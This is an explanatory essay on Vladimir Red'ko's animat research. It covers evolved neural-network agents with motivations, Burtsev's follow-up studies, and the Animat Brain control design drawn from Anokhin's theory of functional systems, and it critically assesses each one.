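# Vladimir Red'ko's animat models of adaptive behaviour

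## What animats are and why Red'ko builds them

An animat is an artificial organism, a computer simulation or a robot, that has to adapt to its environment as an animal does. The word joins "animal" and "robot", and many papers use "agent" for the same thing. Vladimir Red'ko, a Russian physicist and mathematician, builds simulated animats to study how evolution produced human intelligence, especially the logical thinking scientists use.

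Red'ko came to the subject from the physics of electronics. According to Principia Cybernetica's *About Vladimir Red'ko* (1998), he took his doctorate in 1978, worked on the theory of magnetic microelectronic devices at Moscow's industrial research institutes, and in 1979 began studying how highly organised biological information systems arose. He later held posts at institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and his main books are *Evolutionary Cybernetics* (2001), *Evolution, Neural Networks, Intelligence* (2005) and *Modeling of Cognitive Evolution* (2018).

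The field that studies animats is called Adaptive Behaviour. It dates from 1990, the year of its first international conference, and has its own society and journal. In *Каков естественный путь к искусственному интеллекту?* ("What is the natural path to artificial intelligence?"), Red'ko (2006) describes a short-term and a long-term aim for the field. The short-term aim is to find the designs and working principles that let an animal or a robot live and act in a changing environment. The long-term aim is to analyse how the cognitive abilities of animals evolved and how human intelligence emerged from them. Red'ko cares about the long-term aim, and he calls this whole process cognitive evolution.

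Researchers in the field work rather like engineers. They design a control system, put it into an animat, and see whether the animat copes, on the assumption that real animals must have a similar system. Success shows that the design is good enough for the task, but not that any animal uses it.

Most of Red'ko's animats use a neural network, a set of connected simple computing units, as their control system. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network receives signals from the senses and outputs commands for action, and changing the weights changes the animat's behaviour.

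Evolution changes the weights over generations. The animats that do best leave offspring, which inherit the parent's starting weights (the genome) with small random mutations, and selection keeps the mutations that help. Learning from reward, or reinforcement learning, changes the weights within one life. The animat acts, receives a positive or negative number depending on the outcome, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward in future, without being told what the right action was.

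Red'ko (2010) describes a good example of each in *Моделирование когнитивной эволюции* ("Modelling cognitive evolution"). In Rome, Davide Marocco and Stefano Nolfi evolved the controllers of four small robots, each with a network of only five neurons. The robots had to split up so that two went to each of two feeding places. They could hear one another and make sounds of varying loudness. Over 2,000 generations they came to use five distinct levels of loudness as signals, and solved the task fairly reliably with them.

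The learning example is NOMAD, a wheeled robot from Gerald Edelman's Neurosciences Institute in the United States, with about 90,000 simulated neurons. Its designers put it in a room with coloured stripes on the walls and a hidden platform that it could detect only from directly above. They rewarded it for finding the platform and punished it for approaching the walls. After ten to twenty attempts it could find the platform quickly from different starting points. Some of its simulated neurons had become active only in particular parts of the room.

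Red'ko stresses that Soviet researchers were doing this kind of work well before 1990. Red'ko (2007), in *Модели адаптивного поведения и проблема происхождения интеллекта* ("Models of adaptive behaviour and the problem of the origin of intelligence"), names two forerunners. In the 1960s the mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied very simple abstract machines, called automata, that adapt to their surroundings, and his work led to research on the collective behaviour of automata. In the 1960s and 1970s Mikhail Bongard led a project called "Animal", which aimed to model an artificial organism with a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. Red'ko also treats modern reinforcement learning as a development of Tsetlin's theory. This is reasonable as a claim about ideas, since Tsetlin's automata also had to adapt without instruction, but Red'ko gives no evidence that Tsetlin's work influenced reinforcement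 learning.

### The mathematician and the dog

Red'ko builds animats because he wants to understand why mathematical theories, which people develop by thought alone, hold for nature. He set out this puzzle in 2002 in an essay he called openly provocative, published two years later as *Пролегомены к теории происхождения мышления* ("Prolegomena to a theory of the origin of thinking") (Red'ko 2004). The essay starts from physics, which owes its power to mathematics. It points out that a mathematician can build theories even in an isolation cell, without consulting the outside world, and that what goes on in the mathematician's head is nothing like what goes on in nature.

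Red'ko finds the same worry in three earlier thinkers. David Hume asked in 1748 what justifies saying that sunlight causes a stone to warm, when people only see the warming regularly follow the sunlight, and he could find no basis except habit. Immanuel Kant answered that the mind has its categories and rules of inference before any experience and imposes them on nature. In Red'ko's view, Kant examined the adult mind as a finished thing and never asked where it came from, which was excusable before Darwin. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, argued in 1941 that natural selection shaped the categories to fit the world, just as it shaped the horse's hoof, which suits the steppe before the foal is born.

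Red'ko accepts Lorenz's answer but thinks it only hints at a solution. He compares two inferences to make it more definite. The mathematician uses modus ponens, the rule that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true.

{A, A → B} ⇒ B

Then he considers one of Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which has repeatedly been given a signal such as a bell (the conditioned stimulus, CS), followed by meat (the unconditioned stimulus, US). The dog's memory holds a link from bell to meat, so when the bell rings, the dog expects meat and its mouth waters.

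{CS, CS → US} ⇒ US

The two lines have the same shape. Red'ko concludes that logic has evolutionary roots which researchers can think about, and also model.

Red'ko concedes that the mathematician's step is deductive, while the dog's is inductive, a generalisation from experience. He put this more exactly in 2010, writing that in the mathematician's case B is a formal logical consequence of A, while the dog has observed events that follow one another in time and has remembered the connection. He therefore claims only that the simplest deductive rules may have arisen as generalisations of inductive ones.

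The concession does seem to fall in slightly the wrong place.

The dog first learns the link between bell and meat by induction, over many trials. Only its later use of that link, when the bell rings, resembles modus ponens, because a mathematician who applies the rule already has "A implies B" as a premise.

In modus ponens, if A is true and A implies B, then B must be true. The dog's arrow stands for an expectation that can grow or fade. If the bell rings often enough without meat following, the dog stops salivating. Modus ponens also holds for any A and B, whereas the dog needs a link between one sound and one food. A doorbell fits the pattern about as well, since pressing the button closes the circuit and makes the bell ring, but nobody thinks the doorbell is using logic. Evidence that animals use something like a rule would have to show them making the same kind of step with new contents,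 or combining links they had learned separately.

Red'ko's list of evolution's "intellectual inventions" begins with the unconditioned reflex, habituation, the conditioned reflex and chains of reflexes, and ends with logic. He marks the steps between chains of reflexes and logic only with an ellipsis, though they contain most of the difficulty.

Explaining where logic came from also doesn't fully explain why it works. Hooves suit the steppe because horses lived there, but our ancestors never had to cope with electrons, and mathematics works for electrons too. Selection favours useful predictions, which need not be accurate. In Red'ko's simulation of share-trading agents, some predicted price changes about 25 times too large and still traded almost optimally. A simulation cannot settle Hume's doubt, because whoever writes it relies on the logic and mathematics in question. It would still be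 a considerable result if a simulation could explain how creatures that only form expectations gave rise to creatures that can prove things.

### Modelling behaviour without neurons

Red'ko's models are meant to help explain how thinking evolved, but most of them do not copy brains. He defends this with a comparison from physics. Thermodynamics describes heat, pressure and temperature without reference to molecules, while statistical physics describes the same phenomena through the motion of molecules. The two are fairly independent and complement each other. Red'ko suggests that organisms can likewise be studied at the level of behaviour or at the level of neurons and molecules. He suggests that the behavioural level should be more productive at the start, because it is very hard to work out an organism's whole behaviour from the details of neurons, synapses and molecules.

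In the 2004 essay, Red'ko went further and wrote that modellers need not even simulate mutation and selection. They could build separate models of the clever behaviour of a bacterium, a mollusc and a dog, then thread them on an "evolutionary skewer".

This is a sensible place to begin, but the comparison with thermodynamics makes the field seem a little more rigorous than it is. Thermodynamics had exact laws that anyone could check by measurement, and adaptive behaviour has no such laws. Quite different control systems can also produce the same behaviour, so a match in behaviour alone is weak evidence of which one an animal has. NOMAD's builders set a stricter test by requiring that both the robot's behaviour and the activity of its simulated neurons be comparable with biological data.

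### The 2006 collection

In 2006 Red'ko edited *От моделей поведения к искусственному интеллекту* ("From Models of Behaviour to Artificial Intelligence"), a volume of Russian work in this area. KomKniga, part of the URSS group, published the 456-page book in the series "Sciences of the Artificial". Red'ko describes it as a collective monograph. He says that research on adaptive behaviour in Russia depended at the time on the modest efforts of enthusiasts, and he singles out five lines of work.

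Valentin Nepomnyashchikh, at the Institute for Biology of Inland Waters, studies how animals search. He later published a model of searching in caddisfly larvae with Red'ko and Popov. The larvae build a protective tube from particles on the bottom of ponds and streams. Large flat particles save them time and protein, but a larva can judge size only by touch and cannot know in advance how long a search will take. The simulated larva has a motivation, a number representing how strongly it is inclined to go on building. The number falls slowly, varies at random, and rises when the particle under test is larger than the one before. While it is high, the larva attaches particles, and when it drops, the larva looks elsewhere. Red'ko reports that the model qualitatively matches experiments, with both real and simulated larvae attaching mostly large particles and varying widely in how many they attach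 and when they start.

Alexander Zhdanov, at the Institute for System Programming, develops autonomous control systems that use an "apparatus of emotions". An emotion here is roughly a running assessment of how good the system's present state is. Lev Stankevich, at the St Petersburg Polytechnic University, works on control systems for humanoid robots. Anatoly Samarin, at the Kogan Research Institute for Neurocybernetics, builds neural-network models of robot behaviour. Red'ko, with Mikhail Burtsev and Oleg Mosalov, combines neural networks with simulated evolution. Their models include one in which a population evolves control by motivations.

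Red'ko's 2006 and 2007 articles, which both cite the collection, are the best guide to the goals behind it. They present animats as a route to artificial intelligence that borrows from biology, and the origin of human intelligence as the long-term problem. In the 2006 article, Red'ko adds a social purpose, saying that explaining how intelligence arose would interest any curious person and might raise the prestige of science.

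### Five steps towards logic

The same articles sketch a programme for getting from simple animats to human thought:

1. Model animats with natural needs, such as food, reproduction and safety. Red'ko proposed to begin with the "Animat Brain", a design for a control system that draws on the physiologist Petr Anokhin's theory of behaviour.
2. Explain how animals passed from processing raw signals to using generalised concepts. A dog, Red'ko argues, plainly has the concepts "master", "stranger" and "food", although it has no words for them. In 2010 he added a reason why evolution would favour concepts: they save memory and processing time.
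3. Explain how causal links form in an animal's memory, as when a dog learns that meat follows the bell, and how the animal uses them to foresee events.
4. Study how animals draw inferences from such links, and how far their logic resembles the human kind.
5. Study how animal communication arose, how it led to language, and how language in turn helped logic and thought to develop.

Red'ko says that human thinking is closely tied to language, yet he puts language last in his list, after logical inference. If people needed language to reason about arbitrary statements, work on the fourth step would stall until someone made progress on the fifth. Red'ko calls the list an outline, so he may not intend a strict sequence.

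By 2010 researchers had results on several of the steps. Red'ko and colleagues had a simple model of agents with needs for food, reproduction and safety, and other agents had formed elementary generalised images while searching for food on a grid. Evgenii Vityaev and Alexander Demin had built an animat controlled by a form of inductive logic, which could do better than reinforcement learning on a foraging task. Red'ko thought their approach might be extended to study how inductive logic leads to deductive logic, where the comparison with the dog is weakest. He acknowledged that researchers had only small fragments of the picture and could not yet see the whole. In their later slides, *Multilevel cognitive processes*, Red'ko and Sokhova were still working with agents that have basic needs. They called that model "rather simple" and left agents with internal models of the world for the future.

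### A scientific basis for AI?

Red'ko also thinks the programme could be useful to engineers. In his 2006 article, he treats artificial intelligence as an applied field and argues that applied fields depend on serious science. His example is microelectronics, which grew out of solid-state physics in the second half of the twentieth century. Physicists studied solids out of interest, almost regardless of applications, and engineers benefited. He considers the evolution of intelligence at least as interesting, so scientists should want to study it for its own sake, and AI could draw on what they find. The example comes naturally to Red'ko, who spent years on the physics of magnetic devices. It supports his claim that such research would attract scientists, but doesn't establish whether AI needs this particular foundation.

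So far it has not. Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks to predict text written by people, including mathematical proofs, and then training them further with rewards for good answers. The networks learned logic from human writing, without a model of how animals came to reason. Training with rewards does, however, come partly from research on animal learning. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed reinforcement learning, published a simulation of Pavlovian conditioning in 1982, and Red'ko cites it among the early models of the conditioned reflex.

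## How motivations evolved in a population of simple agents

Red'ko's programme starts from animats with natural needs. He had helped to build a model of such animats several years before he wrote the programme down. The model's first author was Mikhail Burtsev, then at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Burtsev, Gusarev and Red'ko presented an early version in *The Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2000), and a full account in English followed in 2001.

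In *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev studied how goal-directed behaviour could arise by evolution. They call behaviour purposeful when a motivation guides it. They gave agents two motivations, one for food and one for reproduction, each a number like the one in the caddisfly model, and observed whether the agents would evolve to use them.

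### A line of 900 cells

The world is a line of 900 cells, each with room for one agent. At every step, a patch of grass appears in each cell with probability P_g, which the researchers varied between experiments. A patch lasts 20 steps unless an agent eats it. Each agent has a store of energy, R, and dies when R reaches zero. It can detect grass and other agents only in its own cell and the two cells beside it.

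An agent performs one of seven actions at each step. Resting for one step uses an amount of energy r. Eating uses 2r, moving one cell to the left or right uses 4r, and jumping five cells in a random direction uses 20r. Trying to mate with the left or right neighbour also uses 20r, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A patch of grass provides 200r, which is enough for 200 steps of rest but only ten attempts at mating.

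Mating succeeds only if two neighbours coordinate their attempts. The parents then give the child 1,000r, and it takes a free cell next to them. If there is no free cell, the child dies.

A small neural network chooses the action. It has nine inputs:

- three for grass, one for each visible cell;
- two for the presence of a neighbour on the left and on the right;
- two for those neighbours' motivation to mate, which the researchers imagine as a visible colour;
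- two for the agent's own motivations.

The agent has seven neurons, one for each action, and every neuron receives all nine inputs. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The curve doesn't change the ranking, so the agent performs the action with the highest sum. Nine inputs and seven neurons make 63 weights, which are the agent's genome.

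A child takes each weight at random from one parent or the other. The program then adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to every weight. The weights stay fixed for life, so these agents don't learn. Agents leave descendants only if they find enough food and mates. The researchers don't score the agents and pick the best as parents.

### Two motivations from one number

The motivation to look for food, M_E, and the motivation to mate, M_R, both depend on the agent's energy:

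M_E = max{(R0 − R)/R0, 0}

M_R = min{R/R1, 1}

The researchers set R0, the "optimal" store of energy, at 10,000r and R1, the level most suitable for reproduction, at 5,000r. An agent with 2,000r therefore has a food motivation of (10,000 − 2,000)/10,000 = 0.8 and a mating motivation of 2,000/5,000 = 0.4. With 8,000r, its food motivation is 0.2 and its mating motivation is at its maximum of 1.

Each simulation began with 200 agents, each with energy of around 10,000r. They all had the same weights, which the researchers chose to give them some instincts. An agent ate grass in its own cell, moved to grass in the next cell, and tried to mate with any neighbour it saw. If it had neighbours on both sides, it jumped away. The weights on the two motivation inputs were all zero, so hunger did not affect the first generation's behaviour. Any effect it had later came from mutation and selection.

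### Three rates of grass growth

The researchers ran a second series in which they suppressed the motivation inputs, and compared the two kinds of population at three rates of grass growth. Their main measure was the number of living agents.

| Chance of new grass per cell and step | Without motivation inputs | With motivation inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1/200 | Died out | Survived |
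| 1/20 | Survived | Survived, with a larger final population |

A rough calculation from the published figures accounts for this pattern quite well. A stationary agent can see three cells, so an average of 3 × P_g new patches of grass, each worth 200r, appear in its view each step. At the three growth rates, that is a gain of 0.3r, 3r and 30r a step. Resting uses 1r and an attempt at mating uses 20r.

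At the lowest food rate, an agent loses energy even when it rests. At the middle rate, it gets enough food to rest but not to keep trying to mate. An agent without motivation inputs tries to mate whenever it sees a neighbour, however little energy it has left. At the highest rate, there is enough food to sustain these repeated attempts. The estimate is crude because neighbours compete for the same grass and each child takes another 1,000r from its parents. But it suggests that motivations helped most at the middle rate because the energy from food there fell between the amounts the researchers had set for resting and for trying to mate.

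Burtsev and his co-authors describe the result as a selective advantage for agents with motivations, but the two kinds of agent lived in separate worlds and never competed. The experiment shows that a population with the extra inputs copes better with scarcity. Such agents also seem likely to drive out the other kind in a shared world, but the experiment did not test this.

### Motivations on top of reflexes

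After the simulations, Burtsev and colleagues analysed what the agents did and summarised it in a few rules. Agents without motivation inputs followed three:

1. If there is grass in view, go to it and eat it.
2. If there is a neighbour, try to mate.
3. If there is nothing in view, rest.

The researchers had supplied the first two as instincts, which persisted as the population evolved, but the third was new. The instinct to jump out of a crowd doesn't appear in the summary.

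Agents with motivation inputs used the same three reflexes, but their energy determined which reflexes were active. When energy was low, they only ate or rested. When it was high, they mostly mated or rested, and sometimes ate.

This requires very few connections. In an example with invented weights, the eating neuron scores 1 when there is grass in the agent's cell, and the resting neuron always scores 0. The mating neuron scores 1.5 if there is a neighbour, minus 2 × M_E. With a neighbour present, mating at 2,000r scores 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so the agent eats if there is grass and otherwise rests. At 8,000r, mating scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the agent mates even if there is grass. Between 2,500r and 7,500r, it eats when there is grass and mates when there isn't. The example leaves out M_R because M_E alone can switch the agent between these behaviours.

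The researchers present the evolved scheme as a hierarchy, with motivations above reflexes. They think its appearance was analogous to the step from simple reflexes to complex ones, an example of what the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called a metasystem transition in his book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In a metasystem transition, a new mechanism evolves that takes control of systems that used to work on their own.

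The comparison with Turchin's transitions works as a description of behaviour. Agents with the same view of grass and neighbours act differently depending on their energy, which changes more slowly than the view. But the network has only one layer of neurons, and the motivation inputs enter the same sums as the inputs for grass, so the network has no upper level. The researchers also built in the motivation inputs from the start, so evolution only had to find useful weights for them, whereas Turchin's transitions are supposed to produce new control mechanisms.

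### Did purpose emerge?

Kimberly Patch covered the model in Technology Research News in January 2002, under the headline "Software agents evolve purpose". Foresight Institute's *Alife* summarises her article. Burtsev told Patch that the most important thing was that "we didn't force agents to follow these needs". He said that the environment set the needs and that only agents that had them could get through selection.

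Red'ko is right that no rule in the program rewarded eating or mating for their own sake. The names of the motivations didn't determine how agents would use them either. The weights on M_E and M_R all started at zero, so the agents could have evolved to ignore them or to use them the wrong way round, but they evolved to use them sensibly. However, the researchers had given the first agents instincts to eat grass and court every neighbour, and had written the formulas that define hunger and readiness to mate. Through evolution, the agents came to hold back from mating when they were short of energy.

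The agents also fall short of what most people would mean by purpose. M_E is supposed to be a motivation to search for food, yet a hungry agent that sees no grass follows the third rule and rests instead of searching. Resting may be a good way to save energy in a world where grass can appear right next to the agent. But the agent can't pursue anything that has gone out of view, because it has no memory and always does the same thing when its nine inputs are the same.

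The evidence is also thin. The published curves are examples, and the researchers don't say how many times they ran the model. A population of 200 might die out by chance, so a single extinction at the middle rate would prove little. The energy the agents use makes that result believable, but repeated runs are still needed to confirm it.

Patch's article also quoted another artificial-life researcher, whom Foresight's summary doesn't name. He suspected that the agents had no motivation in any interesting sense, and that their networks might simply have received better information and used it more effectively.

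This is a serious objection, because both motivations depend only on R. Only agents with the two inputs had a reading of their own energy. The experiment therefore changed both what the agents knew and what they "wanted", so it can't show which change made the difference.

The researchers say they suppressed the inputs by choosing special values of M_E and M_R. If they fixed M_R for every agent, the neighbours' colour, which displays M_R, also carried no information. Agents in the comparison population could not then have told which neighbours were ready to mate, and they lost 20r on every failed attempt.

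A third population could distinguish between the two readings. Its agents would receive raw energy, R/R0, in place of M_E, and a constant input of 1 in place of M_R. They would have the same 63 weights as the agents with motivations, and the neighbours' colour would work the same way in both populations.

The constant makes the comparison fair. Below 5,000r, M_E + M_R/2 always equals 1, so a network with both motivations can produce a constant, but a network with only raw energy cannot. With the constant, the new agents could copy the switch from the earlier example, because −2 × M_E equals −2 + 2 × R/R0 for any energy up to 10,000r. They would lack only the shape of the formulas, in which M_R stops rising at 5,000r and M_E stops falling at 10,000r.

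If these agents did as well as the ones with motivations, the outside researcher would be right that information explained the advantage. But this would also be better evidence for emergence than Red'ko and his colleagues' original experiment, because it would show that agents could evolve a switch between feeding and mating from a plain reading of their energy level, without anyone defining hunger for them. If the agents with motivations did clearly better, the advantage would come from the shape of the formulas, which the designers chose.

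In the 2001 model, the formulas for motivation stayed fixed and only the agents' response to them evolved. Other researchers had already let more of the motivation evolve. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) use "motivation system" to mean the mechanism by which an animal evaluates how its actions affect its reproductive success. They argue that this mechanism has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

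### What Burtsev built next

Red'ko later returned to motivations with Koval', adding a need for safety. Burtsev meanwhile extended the evolutionary approach in three studies that Red'ko did not co-author.

In the first, a direct sequel titled *The model of evolutionary emergence of purposeful adaptive behavior*, Burtsev (2002) again evolved simple agents in a simple world, but gave them a modular neural network. He reports that a hierarchy of goals formed in the population and that the agents' behaviour became more differentiated.

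The second study, *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles* (Burtsev and Turchin, 2006), appeared in *Nature*. Burtsev wrote it with the population scientist Peter Turchin, Valentin Turchin's son. They objected that models based on game theory usually let agents choose from a short list of ready-made strategies. They gave their own agents only elementary senses and actions, connected by a neural network, and let strategies evolve from these.

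*The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), a post on the evolutionary biology blog The Panda's Thumb, describes the set-up. The world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells whose edges joined up, and any number of agents could share a cell. The first agents had three built-in responses. They moved forward if there was food ahead, ate if there was food in their own cell, and otherwise divided in two. Every other weight was zero, including those that would make an agent attack. Each agent also carried a ten-digit marker, which its offspring inherited.

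When agents couldn't perceive the markers, evolution produced three strategies that game theorists already knew. Hawks attacked others and took their resources, doves fled, and "bourgeois" agents stayed at home and fought off intruders. The bourgeois strategy appeared only where a cell supplied enough food for an agent to stay there.

When agents could compare markers, they began to treat relatives differently from strangers. Cooperative doves left a cell to their own kind to avoid competing for its food. "Ravens" did the same but attacked strangers. "Starlings" lived together and attacked intruders as a group if a cell had enough food for several of them. Hunting in packs never evolved, probably because the agents could not travel together.

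These agents sensed their own store of energy directly, with no formula to turn it into hunger. The study shows that quite elaborate behaviour can evolve without designed motivations, but it doesn't supply the control missing from the 2001 model, because it didn't test energy readings against motivations. The claim of emergence is also much stronger here, because the first agents had no built-in instinct to attack, defend a cell or spare their relatives.

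The third study dealt with memory, which the 2001 agents lacked. Lakhman and Burtsev (2012), in *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, used an abstract world of eight switches, each set to 0 or 1. An agent could flip one switch per step, and a goal was a particular sequence of flips. Reaching a goal earned a reward, which then took 30 steps to recover in full, so repeating the same goal was a poor strategy. The agents couldn't sense the reward, but those that collected more had more offspring. Their networks could grow by duplicating neurons and could contain loops that keep a signal circulating after its cause has gone.

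After up to 5,000 generations, agents often acted differently in the same state of the world, depending on what they had done before. Some alternated between two routines, so that the rewards from one could recover while they carried out the other. The choice sometimes depended on at least four past states. Lakhman and Burtsev found two mechanisms behind this. In one, activity circulating in the loops combined with the incoming signals. In the other, a neuron's output fell slowly until it stopped blocking a second neuron, which then started the next part of the behaviour. This mechanism worked rather like a timer and could span up to 30 steps.

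The experiments were far more thorough than those of 2001. In their longer Russian account (2013), Lakhman and Burtsev report results for 18 densities of goals, with 20 random worlds at each density and ten runs in each world, and compare the evolved agents with agents that acted at random. Unexpectedly, agents that had evolved in worlds where switches sometimes flipped by chance collected more reward than agents from steady worlds, even when the researchers tested both in steady worlds. This is probably because chance flips kept putting the agents into new situations, and selection then favoured routines that they could resume from many starting points.

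## The Animat Brain: a control system that predicts the results of actions

Red'ko's next design after the 2001 agents was an animat that predicts the results of its actions. The earlier agents made no predictions, so they could not detect when an action failed to have its usual result. Red'ko took the design's outline from the theory of functional systems, which the Soviet physiologist Petr Anokhin developed between the 1930s and the 1970s.

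### Results instead of reflexes

When Anokhin began, physiologists explained behaviour mainly through reflexes, in which a stimulus triggers a signal that travels through the nervous system and produces an action. Anokhin argued that the result of the action matters more. He used the term "functional system" for a set of nerve cells and organs that work together to achieve one useful result, such as swallowing food or moving to another place.

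The brain has to check whether an action produced the result it needed. In 1935 Anokhin added feedback to his scheme, meaning signals that return to the brain after each action. The brain compares this feedback with a stored expectation, which he called the "acceptor of the result of action".

Red'ko, Prokhorov and Burtsev (2004), in *Theory of Functional Systems, Adaptive Critics and Neural Networks*, list eight stages in an act of behaviour. A person who wants milk in their coffee goes through all of them:

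1. **Afferent synthesis.** The brain combines the current motivation (wanting milk), the surroundings (a carton in the fridge) and memory (milk comes in cartons like that one).
2. **Decision.** The person settles on one action, lifting out the carton.
3. **Acceptor.** The brain forms an expectation of the result, in this case a cold carton with some weight to it.
4. **Action program.** At the same time, the brain prepares a movement that suits the position of the arm.
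5. **Action.** The arm lifts the carton.
6. **Result.** The carton comes up much too fast, because it is empty.
7. **Feedback.** Muscles, skin and eyes send signals about the result to the brain.
8. **Comparison.** The signals do not match the expectation.

The mismatch starts a new afferent synthesis, and the person looks for another carton. The cycle repeats until there is milk in the coffee.

Red'ko and his co-authors acknowledge that Anokhin stated the theory in very general and intuitive terms, to make sense of a large body of physiological data. The theory doesn't specify how a brain computes an expectation or learns to make better ones. Anyone who wants to program a functional system has to supply both mechanisms.

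### The Model and the Critic

The 2004 design gives them an adaptive critic, a learning control system in which one part estimates future reward to guide the choice of actions. This was the field of Danil Prokhorov, who worked at Ford's research laboratory in Dearborn, Michigan, and had written a paper on adaptive critics with Donald Wunsch in 1997.

Each functional system in the design contains two neural networks, a Model that predicts situations and a Critic that values them. A situation is a list of signals from the animat's surroundings and from its own body. At each step:

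1. The Model predicts the next situation for every possible action, such as moving forward, turning left or turning right.
2. The Critic estimates the value V of the current situation and of each predicted one.
3. With probability 1 − ε, the animat takes the action that leads to the predicted situation with the highest value. With the small probability ε, it picks an action at random, which lets it discover better ones.
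4. The animat receives a reward r and observes the situation that actually follows.
5. The Model's weights change to make its prediction more accurate.
6. The Critic's weights change to make its estimate more accurate.

The value of a situation is the total reward the animat can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

U = r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. Red'ko justifies discounting by saying that the further ahead an animat looks, the less sure it can be of the reward.

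The animat can't wait for the whole future before it corrects the Critic. Instead it compares two estimates made one step apart. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose the Critic estimates the value of the current situation at 4. The animat acts, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a situation that the Critic values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. The first situation was better than the Critic had estimated, so it raises that estimate. If the Critic kept its values in a table and had a learning rate of 0.1, the 4 would become 4.15. In a neural network, the correction also changes the estimates for similar situations.

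Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the reward. When the animat first finds food, the situation just before the food gains value. On later attempts, the situations that lead to that one gain value too. Red'ko compares this to solving a maze by finding the last stretch before the goal, then the paths that lead to that stretch, and so on back to the start.

The rule for choosing actions ranks them by the situations they lead to and ignores the reward the animat collects on the way. This does no harm if the reward depends only on the current situation, because it is then the same for every action. But if the reward also depends on the action, the animat can make the wrong choice. Suppose it is next to some food. Eating gives a reward of 1 and leads to a situation worth 2, a total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Waiting gives no reward and leads to a situation worth 2.8, a total of 0.9 × 2.8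 = 2.52. Eating is better, but the animat waits because it compares only 2 with 2.8. To avoid this, it would also have to predict the reward for each action.

Red'ko's 2007 article describes a variant without this problem. Its Critic estimates the value of a situation and an action together, so the estimate already includes the reward for the action, and the variant needs no Model. However, an animat without a Model has no predicted result to compare with the real one, and this comparison is the main part of the design that comes from Anokhin.

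### A hierarchy of functional systems

A complete Animat Brain contains many of these functional systems, arranged in levels. The top system is responsible for survival. Below it are systems for the main needs, such as energy, reproduction, safety and acquiring knowledge, followed by systems for sub-goals. The designers specify these levels, whereas in the 2001 model a simple ranking of motivations above reflexes evolved.

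Only one functional system is active at a time. The action it chooses may be a movement, which the animat carries out at once, or a command that activates a system on the level below. After giving a command, the higher system waits until the lower one finishes and sends back a report. It then compares its prediction with the result and learns from the comparison. A system for finding food could therefore treat "go to the bush" as a single action, even if it takes fifty movements.

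The learning formula discounts by γ once per action, however long the action takes. A higher system would therefore not learn to prefer a bush five movements away to an equally good one fifty movements away, unless the extra effort lowered its reward. Discounting by elapsed time would solve this.

Higher systems can also interrupt lower ones. If a danger signal reaches the safety system while the animat is searching for food, the safety system stops the search and activates a suitable defence. The paper doesn't explain how the safety system can respond while the food system is active, if only one system is active at a time. Some part of the control system would have to monitor constantly for danger.

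Small prediction errors lead only to the usual corrections, which the designers regard as fine tuning. If an error exceeds a set threshold, the animat switches to a coarse search. The probability ε rises sharply in the system that made the prediction and in the systems below it, so the animat tries many more random actions. It may also generate new functional systems at random and keep those that work. Red'ko and his colleagues compare this to Gerald Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism, in which groups of neurons compete and experience selects among them.

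In Anokhin's theory, the acceptor holds the result that the organism needs. In the Animat Brain, the Model instead predicts the result that the animat is likely to get, and the Critic separately judges how good that result is. A surprising result therefore triggers a coarse search even if it is good. An animat registers no mismatch if it correctly predicts that it will find no food, but if it unexpectedly finds a large pile of food, it registers a large mismatch and may start acting at random when it ought to eat. In an earlier design by the same researchers, which was closer to Anokhin's theory, higher systems set explicit goals for lower ones. The researchers thought the 2004 version was more flexible, but still considered explicit goals worth developing.

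The design also protects reliable skills, because neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones. Once a functional system has proved reliable, the animat can copy it into long-term memory and set the copy's ε and learning rates to zero, so that it neither experiments nor changes. The copy then takes priority over the original. If its predictions stop matching what happens, control returns to the original, which can still learn.

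The 2004 paper is a design, with no simulation results. Its authors offered it as a framework for future models.

### The 2006 version

Two years later the group had grown to seven. *Project Animat Brain* (Red'ko, Anokhin and colleagues, 2006), presented at a workshop in Rome, described a new version. The group included the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, Petr's grandson, who had suggested the name "Animat Brain", and Valentin Nepomnyashchikh, who studied the caddisfly larvae.

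In this version, each functional system consists of a Controller and a Model. According to Red'ko's 2006 article, the Controller receives the current situation and directly produces an action. The Model receives the situation and the chosen action, and predicts what will follow. Control then passes along a link to another functional system.

In this description, the animat learns without a Critic. Rewards strengthen the connections that led to them and punishments weaken them, both in the Controller that has just acted and in those active a few steps earlier. Because the earlier Controllers also learn, the animat can build chains of actions in which only the last one earns a reward. As before, a large prediction error starts a coarse search, which can now change the links between functional systems as well.

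The 2006 animat also chooses an action before making a prediction, whereas the 2004 animat predicted the result of every possible action and then chose one. The new order is closer to Anokhin's, in which the acceptor forms after the decision. But the Model no longer helps the animat choose its next action and only helps it notice that something unexpected has happened, which is a considerable loss for a project about how animals came to foresee events.

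The 2006 version also divides behaviour into two repertoires. The primary repertoire is inborn and evolves through mutation and selection of functional systems and the links between them. The secondary repertoire is learned during the animat's life. The terms are Edelman's, but in his theory the primary repertoire forms as an individual brain develops.

This time the researchers included a working model. The abstract of *Project "Animat Brain"* describes it as a model of predictive behaviour in a world of cells with landmarks. It covers one ability the architecture is supposed to provide, but leaves out the competing needs that the hierarchy was meant to manage. In his 2006 article, Red'ko wrote that simulations were under way to check how useful the predictions were, and whether learning chains of actions was compatible with learning cause and effect.

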